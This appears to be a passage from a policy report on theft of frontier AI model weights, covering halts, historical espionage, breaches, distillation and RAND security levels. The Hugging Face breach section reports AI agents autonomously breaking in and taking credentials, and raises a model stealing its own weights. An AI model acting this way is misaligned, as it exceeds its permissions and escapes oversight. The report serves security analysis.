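Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that freely available models have closed the gap with the frontier. The ExploitBench results from the following month contradict this for the hardest attacks. Stolen weights would still be of some help to a group trying to break into well-defended targets. They might also help a group seeking a biological weapon, if the stolen model contained more relevant knowledge than the free ones. The free models are good enough for fraud, or for breaking into firms that are slow to update their software.

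### Why a halt preserves the value of stolen weights

A stolen model soon goes out of date in an open race but not under a halt, and a simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a thief takes the best existing model in month 0, that open-weight models are then 8 ECI points behind it, and that all developers who are free to go on improve their models by 14 points a year. The stolen model's lead over other models, in ECI points, then changes as follows (a minus sign means that the stolen model is behind):

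| Situation and comparison | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, against the best closed model | 0 | −7 | −14 | −21 | −28 |
| Race, against the best open-weight model | +8 | +1 | −6 | −13 | −20 |
| Halt, against the signatories' best model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt with open-weight releases allowed up to the halted frontier, against the best open-weight model | +8 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
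| Halt with no new open-weight releases, against the best open-weight model | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |

Real progress is less steady than this, and the thief might improve the stolen model in the meantime. But in a race, the stolen model is worse than a free download after about seven months. Under a halt that also stops open-weight releases, its lead over free models is the same after two years as on the first day, so the theft has saved the thief two years and is still saving time. Nevo would then be right to say "years", though not for the reason he gave.

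The gap can also grow. Suppose the parties agree to slow down instead of stopping, so that closed models improve by 7 points a year, and they forbid new open-weight releases. After 24 months, the newest closed model is 22 points ahead of anything outsiders can download. Someone who stole it then would gain the equivalent of 19 months of progress at the pace before the agreement, nearly three times as much as at the start. There are good reasons to restrict open-weight releases, since anyone can misuse them, but the restriction makes the remaining secret weights a more valuable target. If the parties instead halted frontier development and allowed open-weight releases up to that level, theft would lose most of its value within a year, but everyone would then have access to the same capability.

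As Finke notes, models would keep improving under a cap on training compute, so a stolen model would slowly lose its lead. The further below today's training runs the parties set the cap, the longer that would take. Scher and colleagues propose to forbid training above 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 66 times that limit. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, as it did until 2023, developers would need about four years to match GPT-5 with a new model under the cap. Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research that produces these efficiency gains, which would make the wait longer.

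A stolen model could lose its value sooner if someone outside the agreement caught up by training. Epoch's seven-month average is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues expect China to need if the United States pauses alone. They expect the next actor to need a couple of years if both countries pause, but that estimate is harder to check. One candidate is the French company Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level eight months earlier. But Medium 3's score is very uncertain, and at the low end of Epoch's range the model was no better than GPT-4 had been more than two years before.

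If an actor in Mistral's position stole the weights, it would need only the time it takes to get the model running, instead of those eight months or two years.

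## What did earlier thefts of strategic technology achieve?

Governments have stolen strategic technology before, and there are estimates of how much time some of these thefts saved. Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb, a metallurgist took designs for uranium-enrichment machines home to Pakistan, and Chinese hackers copied files on American stealth fighters. Each country then spent years turning the designs into hardware, which a thief of model weights would not have to do.

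### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist on the British team that joined the American wartime bomb project. He later admitted that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In February and March 1944, he gave a courier papers on his own work and then another fifty pages (Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*). In June 1945, a month before the first American test, he gave the courier the main elements of the bomb's design (Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*). He also passed on detailed information about the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Others spied on the project too, including the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass.

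The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Klaus Fuchs's spying brought the test forward by six months to two years. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, put the time saved by espionage at one or two years at most. The Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. Without them, the test would probably have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. American intelligence analysts had forecast in 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the spies may have moved the test from within that period to just before it.

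Some of these witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the scientists were angry enough to publish the secret record. They accepted that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said it had left many questions for them to answer. Frank Close, a physicist who wrote a book about Fuchs, gives the theft more credit, judging that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. The two views are compatible, because a country can follow a stolen design closely and still have to make everything needed for the bomb, including the conventional explosives, reactors and plutonium that Flerov mentioned.

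American codebreakers working on wartime Soviet messages linked Fuchs to the leak only in August 1949, the month of the Soviet test, according to the Nuclear Museum. He confessed in January 1950, too late to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, and was sentenced to 14 years in prison. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb that month, mainly in response to the Soviet test. The spies may have shortened the American nuclear monopoly by two years. How much that mattered depends partly on what the United States would have done with the monopoly, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the West was not inclined to use it for an attack or for risky expansion.

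### Khan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in May 1972 at FDO, a Dutch contractor to URENCO. URENCO is a British, German and Dutch consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the form needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

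*Part 1* (2021), a post on the Khan affair, summarises a British government file on Khan's activities in the Netherlands. Because of a misunderstanding, his superiors gave him secret papers that he had no clearance to read, and he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He took documents home, carried a writing pad around the production area and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. The file contains no sign that he had planned this when he arrived, and his loyalties may have changed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. He lost his place on the centrifuge project in 1975 because of security concerns, and according to the Nuclear Museum's timeline, he returned to Pakistan that December with stolen designs. The Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade (2005), citing a trade newsletter, names three centrifuge models that he is thought to have taken and reports that know-how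 for a fourth, more advanced model also reached Pakistan.

Pakistan had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, so using the designs did not violate it. Khan founded an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta in 1976. The designs alone were not enough, so Pakistan bought electrical inverters and 6,200 steel tubes abroad, and Khan kept asking his old contacts at URENCO and its contractors for more information. Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after his return, and it tested several in 1998.

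It is hard to say how many years the theft saved. TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam, points out that Pakistan also had direct help from China and more than a hundred scientists trained in the United States. Still, Khan gave Pakistan working designs for a technology that three European countries had developed together.

The victims realized how serious the theft was only in 1979. Before then, Khan could still travel to the Netherlands and even visited the factory that made the tubes. A court later convicted him in his absence. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the enrichment plant, but restored it in 1981, when it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

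Khan then sold the technology on. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* explains that he took the network that bought parts for Pakistan and turned it into one that sold them. The goods included blueprints, parts, complete centrifuges and uranium gas to feed them, according to the Arms Control Association. His customers were these:

- Iran made a deal with him in 1987 and based its first enrichment machines on his design. The CIA knew of the sale by 1989 but took it for a one-off or a dead end, say Treverton and Arms, in *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme*.
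- North Korea supplied missile technology in exchange for nuclear technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, though it has denied buying enrichment equipment.
- Libya bought designs and components for both centrifuges and warheads, almost a ready-made programme. In October 2003 Western governments seized thousands of centrifuge parts on their way there aboard a ship, the BBC China. Libya gave up its programme two months later, without having built a bomb.

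All three buyers had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a theft by a non-signatory ended up helping signatories to cheat. In Libya's case, this happened nearly thirty years after Khan left the Netherlands. Khan confessed in 2004, and Pakistan put him under house arrest.

### Stealth fighters

In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35, an American stealth fighter then in development. Unnamed former officials said the attack seemed to come from China. The most sensitive data was on computers with no internet connection, according to the news agency AFP's *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009). According to Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Chinese hackers took a total of about fifty terabytes from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China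 had also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies.

Even so, China struggled to match the older F-22, which entered service in 2005. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, followed in 2017. Gilli and Gilli argue that it was still inferior to the F-22, with small extra wings at the front and other features that made it easier to detect. The engine was the worst bottleneck. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing engines for its combat aircraft, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later the engineers reportedly still hadn't found the main cause of its problems. The J-20 therefore entered service with older, weaker engines.

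Gilli and Gilli argue that much of the knowledge needed to build such a plane is never recorded in the files. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. Each knew small but essential details, and they learned many of these only by testing and correcting their own mistakes. Even the original builder can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a nuclear warhead material it had last produced in the 1980s, it had few records and almost none of the old staff, and it needed ten years and more than $90 million.

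Sources disagree about how much time China saved. Gilli and Gilli date the J-20 project to the late 1990s, which makes it about as long as the F-22's twenty years. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) dates the start of development to 2006 or 2007, which would make it about half as long. Even taking as long as the United States could be a sign that theft helped, because China's experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Matt McInnis, an analyst whom The Aviationist quotes, thinks that espionage and Russian help together cut China's lag behind the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. It seems safe to accept the weaker claim of James Anderson, a former Pentagon official, that the J-20 is more advanced than it would have been without the spying.

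Gilli and Gilli's conclusion is also seven years old. By 2026 China had more than 300 J-20s in service, according to National Security Journal's *The J-20 “Mighty Dragon”*. Forsal.pl's *Chiny pokazały nowy eksportowy myśliwiec. Jest tańszy i szybszy od F-35* reports just over 50 of the newer J-35 fighters, compared with more than 1,200 F-35s, and says outsiders don't know whether the J-35's systems combine sensor data as well as the F-35's.

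The United States knew about some of the thefts early but could do little except prosecute the people it caught. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, told hackers in China's armed forces which files to take from Boeing and other companies between 2008 and 2014. Canadian police arrested him in 2014, and an American judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*). The losses may be continuing, and *F-35 Canopy And Weapons Bay Door Loss To China* (Newdick and Rogoway, September 2026) examines the "real possibility" that China now has major parts of the F-35 itself.

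### How stolen designs differ from stolen weights

The 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, by the head of the AI-misuse research nonprofit Palisade Research, uses the F-35 hack as a warning to AI companies. The hackers got in through some of the less secure contractors and then reached others, even though the government badly wanted to protect the plane. This is good evidence that a determined state can steal from a well-resourced defender. But the consequences of stealing weights would come faster than the F-35 case suggests.

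Fuchs, Khan and the Chinese hackers all stole instructions for making something, whereas model weights are the finished product. Stealing them is closer to stealing a working bomb that the thief could then duplicate for the price of a few hard drives. A lack of unwritten knowledge delayed the J-20, but it matters much less here, because the model works whether or not the thief understands how its developer trained it.

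That knowledge matters again if the thief wants to build a better model, because it then needs the developer's algorithmic insights. The J-20 is reasonable evidence of how slow and expensive development can be without such knowledge, though progress may be easier in software than in jet engines, since an AI researcher can often test an idea in days. The fighter programme is therefore better evidence of a thief's chances of becoming a developer than of what it could do with the stolen model.

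Chips are the closest thing to plutonium or centrifuges in this comparison. But the Soviet Union and Pakistan had to build most of their plants after they had the designs, whereas a state may already own data centres, or be able to rent them, before it steals anything. This changes how long the victims have to react:

| What was stolen | When the thief had it | When it led to a weapon | When the victims understood |
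| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb design | June 1945 | August 1949 | August 1949 to January 1950 |
| Centrifuge designs | December 1975 | Mid-1980s (probable date) | 1979 |
| Stealth fighter files | 2007 to 2011 | 2017 | By 2009, for some of the files |

The thieves took between four and about ten years to turn what they stole into a weapon. URENCO's governments took four years to discover the theft of their centrifuge technology. That was still several years before Pakistan had a weapon, but they failed to stop it. A state that already had the chips and engineers might get a stolen AI model running in days or weeks, if the model's architecture caused no trouble. If the developer also took four years to discover the theft, the thief would have been using the model for nearly all of that time.

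The comparison also exaggerates the danger, because nuclear designs stay useful far longer than AI models do. Centrifuges based on 1970s technology were still worth buying in the 1990s, and a 1945 bomb could still destroy a city. A stolen model would keep its value that long only if frontier AI development were halted.

How long a theft stays useful also depends on the thief's purpose. A country can deter an attack with an outdated nuclear bomb, but a fighter has to beat the enemy's current radar and aircraft, so coming second may be worth "comparatively little", as the Gillis put it in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Similarly, an old stolen model could still help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. But like the builders of the J-20, a thief that wants to compete with the leading AI developers has to match rivals that are still improving, unless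 an agreement has halted their progress.

Weights would also be easier to pass on. Khan's customers needed thousands of machine parts, and Western governments could stop a ship that carried them. A buyer of stolen weights would need only a copy of the file from the seller and could get the chips elsewhere.

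## Have frontier weights been stolen yet?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, admitted that intruders had reached some model weights, but nothing suggests these belonged to a frontier model.

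American politicians have asked the developers whether they know of more. In April 2026 Senator Jim Banks and colleagues wrote to the heads of nine companies and requested answers by 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and how that number had changed. They also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats they detected (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The question about policies suggests the senators didn't assume the government would hear about a theft.

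In letters dated 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that Khanna also asked about the companies' defences. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. That lead is about seven months by Epoch's average. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered Reuters, and none of the five companies appears to have published a reply since. Alper writes that few cases of weight theft are known, but doesn't name any.

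### A leak and an insider

The best-known case of weights getting out is the 2023 leak of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Meta announced the models that February and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Meta had reported that a mid-sized LLaMA model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests, so the weights were valuable, though OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 later in March. LLaMA is presumably one of the leaks that RAND counted.

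Nobody had to break into Meta, because many outsiders already had the file. The leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread once they are public, but weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a closely guarded model. It also did Meta limited harm. The company itself published the next version's weights that July.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, stole files from Google about the chips and software in the data centres where the company trains and runs its models, but no account of the case mentions weights. The US Department of Justice charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

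Ding pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. He began in May 2022, and Google noticed only at the end of 2023. By then he had been working secretly with Chinese technology companies. His method worked for documents but would not have worked for terabytes of weights, so the case is closer to theft of algorithmic insights than of weights. But it shows that an employee of one of the world's most experienced technology companies could copy secrets for more than a year and a half without being noticed.

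### Break-ins at AI companies

Most of the known intrusions reached messages or customer records. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI's employees and learned internal secrets, though nothing in the reporting suggests that the hacker reached any weights. According to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, the company told its staff but not the public, who found out from the New York Times the following year. The hacker was a private individual, and some employees worried that if one person could get in, so could China. Bengio and colleagues also mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, with no sign that weights were involved.

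In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The data consisted of names, email addresses, approximate locations and similar details. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that OpenAI found no effect on anything outside Mixpanel's systems.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system carried out an entire attack on the company in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably done it. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, and copying those would have gained them nothing because anyone can download them. But the incident makes Banerjee's idea that a model might steal its own weights more plausible,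 because AI agents have now broken into a technology company without a person directing each step.

The closest case to confirmed weight theft is the breach of Fireworks AI, which runs mainly open-weight models. Hackers used an employee's login details to get into customers' accounts, and Uber, a customer, learned of this on 9 October 2026. Two weeks later, intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks at first reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that the company later admitted the hackers had reached datasets and "incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Inc. Russia's summary of the company's 9 November statement lists model weights among the compromised data.

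These were probably versions of open-weight models that customers had adapted for their own use. Such versions can be commercially important. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, which develops the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor was among the customers affected, though nobody has reported that the hackers took its model. The hackers may not have wanted models at all. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* relays Fireworks' view that they were criminals who steal login details to run AI models at other people's expense or to sell that access.

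So the Fireworks case is not a theft of frontier weights, and it isn't clear that the hackers even kept copies. But it shows that weights can be exposed at a supplier even if the developer protects its own network well, and that a company's first account of a breach may be too reassuring. OpenAI also had to correct its account of the Mixpanel breach. In December it added a clarification to *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), which said that some ChatGPT users were also affected.

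### The distillation allegations

In 2026 American officials have often called distillation theft, though it doesn't involve taking any weights. The chairmen who introduced the joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with the United States. They mainly meant the collection of answers from American models.

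A distiller that wants its model to write better software, for example, might open accounts with a rival, send many programming tasks and train on the answers. Nobody objects when a company distils its own models for purposes such as making a smaller, cheaper version. The chairmen accept that distillation can be legitimate in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They object when distillers use fraudulent accounts or proxy networks (chains of intermediaries that hide where a query comes from), or break a company's terms of service.

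OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in February 2026. The distillers reportedly replaced closed accounts within hours, and in one case redirected half of their queries to a new American model within a day of its launch. In April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy warned in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling American models deliberately and on an industrial scale. Anthropic later linked Alibaba to a campaign of about 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. Drawing on that advisory, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American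 models.

China has rejected such accusations in general terms. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called a House committee's earlier claims about DeepSeek "groundless". In the state newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (August 2026), Chinese industry experts called the new House investigation politically driven and attributed it to fear of losing technological supremacy. That article was about American firms' use of Chinese models, and neither response addresses the accounts and queries that Anthropic counted.

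The detailed evidence comes from the companies that lose business to distillers, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic connected the accounts to Alibaba. But a developer can see its own traffic, and several American agencies have now made similar accusations. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but it is much harder to establish how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

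### What distillation copies and what it misses

The 28.8 million answers in Anthropic's figure contain little text compared with what is needed to train a model from scratch. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, they would total 28.8 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, the share would be under 2%. The distiller would therefore have to train a capable model itself first, and could then use the answers to improve it in selected areas.

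A thief who had the weights could get more from each answer than a customer can. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, which is usually all a customer sees. Someone with the weights can train another model on all the probabilities, which convey much more about what the original has learned. The thief also gets the abilities that a distiller never thought to ask about.

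Developers of reasoning models usually hide the intermediate steps that lead to an answer, partly because these are so useful to distillers, but this protection is imperfect. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI condenses long conversations. Researchers at the security company Xint used the flaw to move records of this reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

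For a company that already trains good models, distillation is probably a reason not to bother stealing weights. It is cheaper and less risky, and it can be repeated whenever a better model appears. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, may show how far a company can get without theft. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. If this is right, stealing Mythos Preview would have given Z.ai this ability only about five months sooner. The committee doesn't show how much of the result came from distillation and how much from Z.ai's own research.

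Distillation is a poor substitute for stealing weights if the thief can't train a good model of its own. It also doesn't work on a model that the developer keeps private, because outsiders can't query it. Signatories to a restraint agreement might well keep their best models private, which would give others more reason to steal the weights. The House committee recommends penalizing illicit extraction, and if the United States makes distillation difficult, a Chinese company or agency would also have more reason to try for the weights.

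### Why a theft might stay secret

The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and published it, because people would have found it and compared it with the original. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one. An intelligence service that had stolen weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, since the developer might otherwise close the route it had used. The developer might also not notice the theft, or might notice and tell only the government.

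To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, and a 25% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 16%. If the chance of the theft becoming public were 90%, as might be true for a group that wanted attention, hearing of no theft should lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%.

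American officials may also have evidence of weight theft that they haven't published. The House committees received classified briefings during their investigation, and their report has a classified annex, though the annex may concern something other than weight theft.

One also cannot infer that the developers' defences work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and gives no reason to think that anyone has solved it. Perhaps few states have seriously tried to steal weights, given how good the free models are.

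The behavior of Chinese companies is weak evidence against a theft. A company with a copy of Claude's weights could generate answers on its own chips, so it would have little need to collect them from Anthropic through 25,000 accounts. Chinese companies' continuing lag behind the frontier is also weak evidence. But an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model for its own work and never share it with Alibaba or Z.ai, and those companies would then go on distilling and lagging.

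## How well do the leading laboratories protect their weights?

AI companies don't let outsiders inspect their defences in detail, so most assessments compare the little they publish with the security scale RAND drew up in 2024. These assessments put the better-protected companies near the middle of the scale, where they should be able to stop a criminal gang but not a determined state.

### RAND's five levels

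RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their money, time, skill and existing access, and described a level of security to stop each class. The attackers' resources in the table come from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), which restates RAND's definitions. Dean wrote it as a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop.

| Level | Whom it should stop | The attacker's resources | Main requirements |
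| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Up to $1,000 and several days | Ordinary good practice, such as regular updates and a second step at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 professionals | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
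| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people | Isolated storage, limits built into the hardware on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

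Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The layers are separate defences, so an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the rest. RAND wants so many layers at the highest level because it assumes that a capable state knows of software flaws the defender does not know about.

The classes describe operations rather than countries. RAND says that leading agencies can carry out operations of the fourth class more than 100 times a year, but that even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful of operations. A laboratory therefore needs SL5 only if some state ranks the laboratory's weights among its most important targets. An agreement to halt AI development would make that more likely, because a stolen model would then keep its value for years.

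RAND also listed 38 routes by which an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising people's login details
- undermining the system that controls access
- going round the main defences, for instance through a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI systems
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting data
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
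- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of these routes somewhere. Eight of them are probably feasible only for the two highest classes of attacker, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have prepared for them. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because an attacker can choose the easiest way in. Describing a company as "at SL3" can therefore mislead, since it may have some SL4 measures and still lack something basic.

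### How far the levels rest on judgement

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the study's conclusion says 31), 14 of whom worked for frontier AI companies. The experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. Some gave comments or ranges instead of scores, so the published figures are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred. RAND used these figures to help decide which defences belonged at each security level.

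The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough to keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The lower levels are therefore fairly reliable, but the upper ones are better read as informed proposals.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a drastic cut, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Dean guessed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American laboratory could work with the weights in late 2024. He also guessed that about 0.5% of the staff with access to its secrets were leaking them to a foreign power, a percentage he based roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each person with access to the weights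 independently had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be over 99% among 1,000 people, 63% among 200 and 14% among 30. Dean's percentage is very uncertain, and a spy would still have to get a huge file out of the building or the network. But a company can reduce the number of people with access more easily than it can identify any spies among them.

The experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some thought these limits extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them useless and harmful to legitimate work. The DeepSeek figures from earlier suggest that both sides could be right in different cases. If a token takes up four bytes, the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's model generated in a day came to about 0.7 terabytes, roughly the size of the model itself at 8 bits per weight. A limit that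 allowed the service its normal output would therefore let a thief who controlled the whole service remove the model in about a day. But one eight-chip machine, at 14,800 tokens a second, puts out only about 59 kilobytes a second, and a thief limited to that rate on a single machine would need about 131 days.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), separate from RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under ASL-3, a standard meant partly to protect weights from theft. The company's earlier plans for ASL-3 required several people to approve access to the weights and made that access temporary. They also included fake weights as bait for intruders and regular searches for listening devices.

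Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that the standard was meant to stop. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the two standards aren't equivalent even though they share a number.

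Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to SL4 on its own, but recommends roughly that level for the industry once a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or once models could do the work of all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Its own commitments at the second threshold include ambitious research projects on security, which it had already started by April 2026. It also publishes a roadmap of safety and security goals, but says these are "not hard commitments".

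Anthropic's recommendation for automated research seems inconsistent. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing a model wouldn't make even teams backed by the leading states much more dangerous. It then suggests that SL4 would probably be enough, although RAND designed SL4 to withstand those states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones.

Anthropic also makes an exception for members of a credible industry-wide safety regime. It would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, while actors inside it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This would save money if all the most capable states joined, but a signatory could still steal another's weights without training a model itself. The exception is therefore safe only if the regime could also detect or deter theft between members.

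OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model the company expects to reach the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if it never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post on protecting models in internal use, welcomes this principle but finds the details of the extra security vague or missing. An unreleased model may be the most valuable one to steal, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of any publicly released model at writing exploits.

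Google DeepMind's published plan was weaker when Nevo examined it in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, the plan aimed only for SL2, which isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo wrote that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026), so Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's may have improved since.

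### Where the laboratories stand

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. She leads a group that works with the laboratories on security, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company states its level publicly.

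Dean had made a similar estimate a month earlier. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, mainly because they weren't ready for disloyal employees, and thought that Google might be at SL3. He used a stricter version of RAND's levels, under which a company must have a 95% chance of holding off the relevant attacker for two months. His forecast for the leading American company went as follows:

- It would stay at SL2 until 2026 and reach SL3 during that year, mostly by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres.
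- China would steal its most advanced model in early 2027, and the company would respond by moving to SL4.
- With the government's highest priority behind the effort, the company would need about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5.

The forecast has held up quite well so far. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written about a year later, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3 and says that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures. Anthropic allows only approved software to run and limits how fast data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware. These three estimates aren't fully independent, since people in this small field read each other's work, and none comes from a published test of a company's defences.

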